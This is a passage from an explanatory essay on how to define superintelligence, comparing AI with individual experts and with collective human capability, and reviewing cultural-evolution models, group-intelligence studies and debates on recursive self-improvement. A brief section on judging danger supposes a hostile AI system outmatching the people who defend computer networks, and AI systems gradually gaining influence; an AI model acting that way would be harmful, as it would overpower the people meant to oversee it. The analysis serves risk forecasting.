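Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case of the problem of a rising human bar, in which humans could pass any test at the level of ASI by first inventing ASI and then giving it the test. They chose 2010 partly to rule this out, since they judge that their group could not build an ASI and put it to work within its ten years.

Defining collective human capability as of a fixed date makes it possible to judge whether AI has met the standard. Assessments made in 2027 and 2035 use the same standard, and a forecast made today still means the same thing when it falls due. Progress is also easier to interpret, because the standard stays the same as AI capability changes.

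Nobody can actually run this contest, though, because nobody can assemble 30,000 experts who have forgotten everything since 2010. A judge has to estimate what they would have achieved, and the obvious evidence is what research fields did achieve during the 2010s. But the AI system has probably read those results, which gives it an unfair advantage. Problems that a field worked on throughout the decade without solving would be a fairer comparison, but few single problems have ever had tens of thousands of people working on them.

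A fixed bar also becomes less relevant over time. Using Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a biologist can now predict in an afternoon the shape of a protein that a large laboratory in 2010 might not have worked out in years. Beating the 2010 laboratory at this task is not much of an achievement if an ordinary user of current software can do it too.

A moving date is useful because it shows who leads now. A government that wants to know whether its own experts could still check an AI system's work cares about the people and tools it has, not what experts could have done in 2010. Arnold's standard also seems to move, since he allows that people could stop a system from being overwhelming by raising their own intelligence or by using carefully controlled AI to guard against it.

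If the comparison date moves, someone has to decide which AI tools the human group can use. The group might have no AI, last year's AI, every system except the one under test, or every system. Allowing every system except the one under test can hide AI's advantage over people working without it, though the rule seems fair. Suppose three companies have equally good systems. Whichever one the judge tests, people using the other two will always roughly match it, so no system ever beats humanity, even if the people only pass on what the machines wrote.

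### People who use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, well-known critics of the idea that superintelligence is on its way, would let people use every AI system when human capability is compared with AI's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and they reject the view that biology fixes human ability at a level machines can overtake. An advance in AI will therefore often raise human capability as well as AI capability. Their original essay went further and denied that AI is in any useful sense "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI".

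There are good reasons to count the AI systems people use as part of collective human capability. People don't usually compare a computer with an engineer who lacks one, because engineers have computers. AI systems have so far done most of their useful work in the hands of people, and many earlier machines also made their users more capable. It therefore seems unreasonable to exclude humanity's best tools when asking how far it will fall behind.

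*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the claim is true "by construction", because Narayanan and Kapoor define the human side as people plus AI, so every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in human capability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes a similar point with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. That paper "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, partly by arguing that a human standing on top of a train is larger than the train.

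Let *A* be the result that an AI system gets alone and *T* the result that a person gets with its help. *T* is never lower than *A*, because the person can copy the system's answer. The amount that the person adds, *T* − *A*, can change. Suppose *A* and *T* are 60 and 80 in one year, 90 and 95 some years later, and finally both 99. The person's contribution falls from 20 to 5 to 0. By the end there is no reason to involve the person, even though the system alone never scored higher than the person did with its help.

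Something like this happened in chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the human stopped being useful around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think chess is unusual because a computer's speed matters so much, and that in many other fields people are already close to the best anyone could do, given how much depends on chance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. People were evidently far from the limit there, and speed wasn't what held them back. But biologists use AlphaFold as a tool, so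 by Narayanan and Kapoor's way of counting, it made humans better at predicting structures.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting is easier to test than their general position. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The AI Futures Project answers that the supposed human limit has kept moving. In 1980 it would have been professional pundits, in 2010 individual "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of prediction), and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without special tools. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is their own point, since they never thought human performance was fixed. Their prediction is testable because it limits the teams to simple tools. If a team were free to copy an AI system's forecasts, the system could never outperform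 it.

Genewein and colleagues' stricter alternative, "human obsolescence", turns Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison into a test that a machine could pass. A system passes if it performs virtually identically with and without the help of a large group of humans, or in the symbols above, if *T* − *A* is about zero. This is harder than beating the 2010 experts, possibly much harder, because people may still add something long after AI has surpassed anything they could do without it. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless keep the 2010 version, partly because "obsolescence" could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

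Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that RSI would lead to superintelligence, because improving its own design wouldn't let an AI system remove outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved.

### Which standard for which purpose

Goldfeder and colleagues think that anchoring benchmarks to human performance has little to do with how machines become superhuman. They would drop the human comparison and measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That may be good advice for people who build AI, but their own target is a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which brings back the comparison without specifying whether it means one human or many. A forecaster has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on what the forecast is for.

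The 2010 experts are a good choice for judging the pace of science, because research fields are about that size and the result converts directly into a speed of ten years of a field's work in one year. However, the comparison applies only to a single problem. A system that needs a whole data centre to outdo one field can't outdo 500 fields at the same time, so forecasting the pace of science as a whole also requires estimating how many such efforts the available hardware could support.

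Judging whether a system is dangerous means comparing it with what a group much smaller than humanity can do now. People would oppose a hostile system with only the effort they could organise in time, which might be a small part of what they are capable of. If 100,000 people defend the world's important computer networks and a system can beat them, it is dangerous, whatever the other eight billion could have done with a year's notice. A system that couldn't do this itself but could quickly build one that could is nearly as worrying. A system that passed Arnold's standard would therefore be more than capable enough to be dangerous, and waiting for that before acting would probably mean acting too late. Arnold separately worries about large numbers of weaker systems that are each under control but together gradually gain influence.

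The effect on jobs depends on *T* − *A* and on the cost of the human's work. If an AI system alone produces a report worth $1,000, and an hour of an editor's time raises its value to $1,030, a firm will keep an editor who charges $20 an hour and drop one who charges $50. People can therefore lose work before the system reaches human obsolescence, while they still add value. They can also keep work after that point. The economist Alex Imas, whom *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, expects people to spend a growing share of their money on things whose value is inseparable from the person who provides them. For example, a customer who wants a human teacher may still want one even if the teacher adds nothing to the lesson.

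To tell whether AI has taken over its own development, we need to look for the crossover, after first deciding whether the people who make the chips count among the "others".

### One word for two standards

A survey of AI experts shows how easily a forecast's meaning can change between the question and the report. Vincent Müller and Bostrom conducted the survey in the early 2010s, and a copy appeared online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked respondents to suppose that machines had reached roughly human level, and then to give the probability that machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within a further two years or thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The report presents these as probabilities of "superintelligence".

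The question describes a version of the individual standard that leaves out some professions. The experts' 75% is at most an upper bound on the probability that machines will outdo whole research fields, because a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything would also beat every individual in most professions. A reader who has just read Genewein and colleagues could easily mistake the 75% for a forecast of that outcome.

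Two groups in the survey also gave different answers to the same question. For the thirty-year horizon, the median was 90% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and 50% among highly cited AI researchers. This gap reflects different expectations rather than different definitions, although the groups may have read "greatly" differently.

The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart in conversation. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2035 and another gives 15%. The first may mean a system that beats the best person on every test, and the second a system that beats 30,000 experts who have ten years. Both might give 80% for the individual standard and 15% for the collective one. They can find out whether their forecasts differ by telling each other the group's size, time and tools, and then each forecasting both standards.

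## Estimating how much a collective adds to its members

Two forecasters who have agreed on a human group and its size, time and tools must still estimate *G*(*t*) − *m*(*t*), the amount by which the group outperforms its best member on a task. If this difference is small, a system that has passed the individual standard needs to improve only a little more to match the group. Nobody has measured the difference for a research field or an economy. The evidence comes from prehistory, laboratory games, small teams and one chess match, and researchers disagree about much of it.

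### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna think people owe most of their apparent cleverness to cumulative culture, which each generation inherits and improves. They call a population that learns this way a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) argues that innovations require a specific innovator "no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron".

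Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that the rate of innovation depends heavily on how many people each person can learn from, how accurately people copy one another, and how much their ideas differ.

Online programming contests show this process, because entrants can copy and alter each other's code. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers 14 years of these contests. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1. Each entry borrowed from only a few others, but repeated copying eventually combined ideas from many people. The copying also made entries more alike, which could leave a contest with fewer ideas to draw on later.

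Cumulative culture helps the best single person and an AI system as well as the group. The person has been to school, and the AI system has trained on a large part of what people have written down. Cumulative culture therefore gives the group an advantage only through knowledge that neither of them has.

### Henrich's model of skill and population

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how a large population can maintain skills that a small one loses, even if everyone in both is equally able. Suppose *N* people make fishing nets, each with a skill level *z*, and their average skill is *z̄*. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. The change in average skill can be derived in three steps.

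1. Skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side and a spread of *β*. In a population of *N*, the best person is on average *β* ln *N* above the mean.
2. Copying is inaccurate. The most likely result falls short of the best net-maker's skill by *α*. Some learners do better through luck or experiment, and the long tail puts the average result *βε* above the most likely one, where *ε* is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up at the best person's skill minus *α* plus *βε*.
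3. Adding the two steps gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from variation and from having more people among whom to find a skilled person to copy. They balance when *N* = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*), so if *α*/*β* is 7, the critical population is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A smaller population loses skill with each generation and a larger one gains it.

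Each increase of 1 in *α*/*β* multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. The table applies the formula to three invented skills.

| Skill | *α*/*β* | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to copy | 5 | 83 | +3.87*β* | +2.26*β* |
| Harder | 7 | 616 | +1.87*β* | +0.26*β* |
| Hardest | 8 | 1,674 | +0.87*β* | −0.74*β* |

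When the population falls from 4,000 learners to 800, people improve more slowly at the first two skills and start to lose the third.

A larger *β* means that learners make more varied mistakes. This helps because everyone in the next generation copies the best result, so the population keeps the lucky mistakes and drops the others.

*N* is the number of people who can learn the skill from one another, not the total population. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 people in Tasmania at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which reduces the number to 1,000. He then leaves out older people who were unlikely to take up new practices, which reduces it to 800. At the same ratio, 616 learners correspond to a population of about 3,100.

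### Did Tasmania lose its hardest skills?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools become rarer in Tasmania's archaeological record from about 8,000 years ago and disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, but stone tools got slightly better. Henrich's model predicts this pattern if isolation reduced *N*, because people would lose skills that were hard to copy and keep improving easier ones.

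Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their climate. Henrich replies by comparing them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place. The Fuegians fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

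Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its use here. They point out that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

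Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment, and only two of those studies found the predicted link with population size.

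Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argue that people often learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is noticeably better. The 2004 paper already allowed for such a mixture. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, and their parents otherwise, the formula for Δ*z̄* is multiplied by *p*. Skills then change more slowly, but the critical population stays the same unless *p* is zero. Henrich and colleagues also object that the negative studies used headcounts instead of the number of people in contact, that some of the studies reused much the same data, and that one tested nothing.

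The algebra answers the objection about parents. The complaint about headcounts is also fair, but it makes the theory harder to confirm as well as to refute, because nobody has a good count of who was in contact with whom thousands of years ago. On Tasmania, Vaesen and colleagues seem to have the better case. Henrich and colleagues left that evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. The model is best taken as a clear account of how the number of people in contact could matter, and it provides little evidence of how much it did.

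### Group size in the laboratory

*Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. In it, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew his own designs over 15 rounds. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch, and players could see their teammates' designs and scores before trying again. Most players began with designs worse than the one in the video, but in groups of 8 and 16 the final designs were as good or better. Groups of 8 did about as well as groups of 16, so the benefit of adding people may have run out at around eight.

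Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. At the least, the result seems to depend on how one measures a group's performance. A group of 16 has twice as many chances as a group of 8 to produce one excellent design, even if its members learn nothing from each other.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that varied the number of people each learner could learn from. In the first, beginners learned an image-editing program from either one or five members of the previous "generation", then served as models for the next. Over ten generations, skill improved only when learners had five models. The second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots, and skill declined faster when learners had only one model.

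*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports a different result for paper planes. The study tested 543 students in chains of eight generations. Each student inspected planes from the previous generation and then built one. When students saw one plane, the distance flown rose by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the last. With two planes it rose by 0.22 metres and with four it fell by 0.23 metres, but neither is a clear change. Students who saw four planes had better ones available to copy, but copied less accurately.

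The results probably differed because Muthukrishna's participants could ignore bad examples more easily. They knew everyone's scores, and in the first experiment they tended to copy the best. Fay's participants had to look at every plane, and may have had too much to remember. If this explanation is right, adding people helps when something directs attention to the best work. Research fields have journals, reviewers and reputations for that purpose. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) credits scientific, legal and political institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

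Fay and colleagues also had some students work alone, building eight planes each. Their planes improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as in the chains where eight people built one plane each. The researchers advise caution about this comparison because the solo students had more practice. But that extra practice is relevant to what a collective adds, since one person taking eight turns did about as well as a group of eight.

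The experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) comes closest to measuring a group's advantage. It used people and computer-controlled learners, and groups produced virtual artefacts more complex than any isolated individual could produce in the same time. Large groups with only partial contact between their members did best, perhaps because complete contact leads everyone to the same idea too early. With more time, a person working alone might have caught up.

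### Group intelligence and the best member

Psychologists have also asked whether groups have something like an IQ. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a mixture of puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which they called *c*, explained about 43% of the variation in their first study. It was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and when no one dominated the conversation.

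Other psychologists doubted this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar experiments and reported in 2017 that members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether there was a general factor at all. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. They had much more data than the critics, although some of it came from Woolley, whose claim was in dispute.

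This literature is less useful for estimating *G*(*t*) − *m*(*t*) than its name suggests, because it compares groups with other groups, and a group can have a high *c* even when its best member would have done better alone. It does support the requirement that the human rival be "well-coordinated".

Group IQ scores also need careful interpretation. The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg wrote in VentureBeat in 2024 that groups of 35 randomly selected people averaged an IQ of 128 when they answered test questions together. The groups used software that connects their discussions through AI. Groups of 6 to 10 had scored 114 with an earlier version of the software. Rosenberg has a commercial interest in the result because his company, Unanimous AI, develops the method.

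On the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 35 random people would on average have an IQ of about 132, and the best of eight about 121. On Rosenberg's figures, then, the groups did far better than their average member but slightly worse than their best member would be expected to do. The groups may still have gained something, because a real group often doesn't know who its best member is. But someone judging an AI system already knows to compare it with the best person, so a group score of 128 doesn't raise the standard the system has to meet.

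An IQ test is also unlikely to reveal a large group advantage, because one person can hold each question in mind and answer it without a colleague's knowledge.

### Knowledge that no member holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shipping agent knows which vessel will leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Prices let people act on such facts without learning them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it without hearing about the mine. Hayek was arguing against central planning, because even a brilliant planner would lack these facts. A brilliant machine would lack them too, unless people or sensors supplied them.

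Hayek's foreman could tell somebody about the machine if asked, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that people can't put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but can't explain how.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, uses the chipmaker TSMC as an example of an organisation whose knowledge no single member holds. If making an advanced chip took 1,000 steps and a mistake at any of them ruined it, a 99.9% success rate at each step would mean that only 37% of chips worked. At 99.99%, about 90% would. Engineers have to make that small improvement at every step, and the one who makes it for etching may know very little about polishing. Some of the knowledge is in notes and machine settings, and some is in the habits of people who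 know which colleague to call when a batch looks wrong.

TSMC has had trouble moving this knowledge even within the company. In 2023 it delayed the start of production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to train workers there. American labour unions disputed this explanation. But TSMC would presumably have had less need to send technicians if its documents had contained everything the work required.

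*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a 2022 review, discusses cases like this in which a group has knowledge that no single member has. Such cases are the best evidence that a group can have a large advantage over its best member, since a higher IQ or a longer career would not give one engineer the knowledge held by the others. They are also a problem for an AI system that has learned mainly from published text, even if it does well in exams.

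Machines may still be able to acquire tacit knowledge by learning from examples. Polanyi's own example was recognising faces, which computers now do very well. They learned from labelled photographs, without anyone explaining how people do it. A system with access to years of sensor records from TSMC's factories might likewise learn things that no engineer could have written down, and could combine records from steps that no single engineer has worked on. TSMC owns those records and keeps them secret, which is a bigger obstacle than the knowledge being tacit. But there may be few records from which to learn who can be trusted or what a supplier will do in an emergency.

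### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

Large groups can also waste most of their members' effort. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team called the World. Each side had a day for each move. Four young experts suggested moves for the World, anyone could vote, and the World played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

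Yudkowsky treats the game as a hint that human effort combines poorly, and raises the same doubt about civilisation as a whole. If thousands of players can't combine their thinking well enough to beat one champion, an AI may not need the thinking power of eight billion brains to outdo humanity. That would support the view that the gap between the two standards will close quickly.

Kasparov's win is weaker evidence against collective ability than the size of the World team makes it seem. He wasn't on that team, so his win doesn't show that the group did worse than its own best member. The World probably played better than any of its leading members could have alone. It gave Kasparov a hard fight, and he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the 50,000 voters added little beyond a vote for an expert's suggestion, so counting them as full-time analysts exaggerates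 how much effort was wasted. Chess also suits a single mind unusually well, because one person can keep the whole position in mind and follow one plan from start to finish, whereas no one could make a chip alone.

One of the scenarios Yudkowsky describes without endorsing is far more pessimistic about large groups. In it, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone. If *n* copies did 1 + ln *n* times the work of one, a million would do about 15 times as much. Henrich's formula also contains a logarithm of the population, but there it sets how fast skill grows in each generation. This is much less pessimistic, because a population that gains slightly more per generation can be far ahead after a hundred generations.

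### Putting a number on parallel effort

The parallel exponent, *λ*, measures how a group's output grows with its size. If *n* equal workers do *n*^*λ* times the work of one, *λ* = 1 means no effort is lost, and *λ* = 0 means the group does no more than one worker. Economists use the same formula for research, where a value below 1 usually represents duplicated effort.

For a group of 50,000, the size of Kasparov's opposition, it gives these results.

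| *λ* | 50,000 people do the work of | Doubling the group multiplies its output by |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | about 224 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | about 3,300 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2 |

An AI system that does the work of 1,000 people would produce more than four times as much as this group if *λ* is 0.5, but less than a third as much if *λ* is 0.75. A forecaster who is unsure of *λ* therefore can't say which would produce more, even if they know everything about the system.

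Measuring *λ* on a small team gives only a rough estimate of what a large group can do. Suppose ten engineers do five times as much work as one. Then *λ* is ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70, and 50,000 engineers would do about 1,900 times as much work as one. If the ten had done six times as much, *λ* would be 0.78 and the figure for 50,000 would be about 4,500. A modest difference in the small team therefore more than doubles the estimate for the large one. *λ* may well also change as a group grows, since ten people can all talk to each other but 50,000 need managers.

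*λ* also differs between kinds of work. It is close to 1 for counting ballots, probably close to 0 for choosing a chess move, and possibly above 1 for invention. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found in 2007 that the number of new patents in American cities rises roughly as population to the power 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many. Henrich and colleagues cite this work as evidence that larger populations innovate more, and argue that the know-how behind innovation can't simply be written down and sent elsewhere. But inventive people also move to big cities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more inventive a given group would become if it grew. Whether copies of an AI system would have a higher *λ* than people is a separate question.

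The formula doesn't work for tasks that one person can't do at all. If a worker alone produces nothing, multiplying that output by *n*^*λ* still gives zero, whatever *λ* is. Making TSMC's chips is closer to this case than to counting ballots, so estimating how many individuals the company is "worth" will miss much of what it can do.

It also leaves out accumulation over time. *λ* describes people working side by side with the same knowledge and tools, but a group that works for long enough improves both. Suppose each year's work makes everyone 2% more productive the next year. After 200 years, each person would produce about 52 times as much as at the start. If *λ* is 0.5, the group would have to be about 2,800 times as large to achieve the same increase by adding people.

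## Asking whether beating any one person is enough to start self-improvement

Good argues that a machine that beats any individual would lead to an intelligence explosion. If his argument is sound, the advantage of groups over their best members may not matter for long, because a system that met the individual standard would soon improve itself past any group. If it isn't, a system could beat any individual and still contribute very little to building its own successor.

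### Good's inference in four steps

Good's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

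The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. "Designing machines" can mean what one engineer does in a working day, or what a company and its suppliers do over several years. Under step 1, the machine is better than any engineer at the engineer's job. That doesn't by itself make it better at the company's job, which step 3 requires, because it took one or more companies to produce the first ultraintelligent machine.

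Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers who each do one unit of design work a day, and together they take two years to design a new AI model. The model does 50 units a day, so it far surpasses the best of them, but working alone it would need 20 years to complete an equally difficult design. A model that did 5,000 units a day would need about ten weeks. Both models satisfy step 1, but only the second would outpace the people who built it. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how far the machine surpasses people, which his definition doesn't specify.

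Good had already described some of what is missing from the inference. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected people to educate a machine and "teach it its own construction" before asking it to design a larger and more economical one, so it would start with its designers' knowledge. He also expected machines to exchange information so quickly that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several", while human committees had to rely on speech. These additions make the inference much stronger, but the machine is now a well-informed group, and being cleverer than any one person is only part of its advantage.

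Step 4 can fail even if the earlier steps hold. Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy has published an argument that machine design may have diminishing returns, as chess does. If so, each machine would improve on the last by a smaller amount, and Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow would be too strong.

### Hanson's tool company

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI project could suddenly pull away from the rest of the world. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

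Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each round of better tools to make the next. It plans to stay secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He says that tools have always helped to make other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

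The closest real case Hanson knows is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, but the tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

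Hanson makes a similar point about minds in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. New York works well because millions of people have got many details right, and nobody understands enough of them to design a vastly better city from scratch. He expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

Yudkowsky answers in the debate that the most important factor is how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. Engelbart's team got better tools but kept the same brains. This weakens Engelbart as a precedent, since his tools did none of the designing. An AI would still need thousands of small insights, but if it could run its own trials, it might produce many of them without a large community.

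Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether improvements would spread. Hanson thinks that early farmers and early industrialists gained smaller leads over their rivals than the winners of earlier transitions did, mainly because information leaked more easily. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky says China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could easily import existing knowledge. He contrasts this with chimpanzees, which fell further and further behind our ancestors because they couldn't import the genes that were improving our ancestors' brains. If AI systems can easily adopt each other's improvements, progress will look more like the Chinese case. Yudkowsky leans towards expecting a single project to pull ahead, but says that open-source chess programs moved him some way towards Hanson's view, because sharing algorithms made them improve faster.

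Even if Hanson is right about this, AI systems together might still outdo humanity, although no single system could. Yudkowsky points out that if improvements spread through an economy of AI systems, they would pass easily from one machine to another but not into human brains.

### Has civilisation been improving itself all along?

Some critics accept recursive self-improvement but say that civilisation already does it. The software engineer Ramez Naam made this case in 2010, and Vinding quotes him in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam argues that groups of people who work together with software and vast stores of knowledge are already superhuman intelligences, and that some of them improve themselves. Intel, for example, uses giant teams and powerful computers to design its processors. Better processors let it run more detailed simulations and automate more of the work, which helps it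 design the next processors. Yet Intel and other large technology companies have grown more slowly as they got bigger.

Intel is a good counterexample to the idea that anything smarter than a person will set off an intelligence explosion once it can improve itself. It is less helpful for predicting what AI will do, because each new processor sped up the calculations but didn't change the engineers. Intel could have paid for twice as many researchers to try to produce new chips twice as fast, but it didn't. Yudkowsky infers that its most valuable discoveries had to come one after another. More researchers, human or artificial, wouldn't speed up such a sequence much, although faster ones might.

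In a 2014 post that Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam makes a better comparison than Good's by comparing an AI with the entire team that built it, "not just a single human". He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as its team could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

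The 70% figure doesn't fit Naam's own set-up. If a team with an intelligence of 1 has just designed an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI should manage a design twice as difficult as its own. Its successor would have an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.83. The next would reach 3.36, and the series would approach 4 without passing it. So the AI improves itself but then stalls, as in most of the models in Naam's follow-up post.

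Gwern objects that Naam keeps the AI's resources fixed. If each AI could put ten times as much work into its successor, the limit in this example would be 40 instead of 4. The calculation doesn't show whether an intelligence of 40 on this scale would be enough to outdo all human research, but it does show that the limit depends heavily on what other resources the AI can get.

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, agreed with Naam in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that civilisation has long been improving itself through books, computers and science, and that better brains won't change this process any more than earlier inventions did. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang agreed in The New Yorker in 2021. As de Vries reports in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as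 a whole, not in individuals.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He accepts that civilisation improves itself if self-improvement means any process with a positive feedback loop. But a nuclear weapon also has such a loop, and it runs much faster than an economy's, so he argues that a long history of slow loops doesn't show that the next one will be slow.

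The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who replied on the blog Windows on Theory in the same year, agrees with more of the essay. He accepts that intelligence alone seldom gives a person influence, and he expects progress to come from better tools and understanding rather than from simulated geniuses. But he disagrees with Chollet about speed. He says science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. For example, physicists run computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

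Barak's position shows that one can believe civilisation is what improves itself and still expect the improvement to speed up. AI systems are part of civilisation, so its self-improvement gets faster if they do more and more of its research. The belief therefore counts against a lone machine that outpaces everyone else, but not against an intelligence explosion in which many people and machines take part.

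### How much intelligence depends on its surroundings

Chollet also argues that intelligence can't grow very far on its own. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Scientists today depend heavily on computers, notation and colleagues, and Chollet compares one scientist's thinking to a single transistor on a chip. Out of billions of people, none has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and he concludes that a superhuman AI won't be able to do so either.

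The last step is the doubtful one, because it applies what one human can do in one lifetime to a machine that may be faster and larger and may work for longer. Yudkowsky adds that the cleverest people aren't much of a guide, because their brains are only slightly different from everyone else's. John von Neumann didn't take over the world, but his brain wasn't a hundred times the usual size, so we can infer little from his example about what a mind that large could do.

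Yudkowsky's example is the board game Go. Even the most talented person couldn't reinvent centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat a professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo started with human games, which gave it that accumulated knowledge without years of study. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can outdo everything a human tradition has accumulated.

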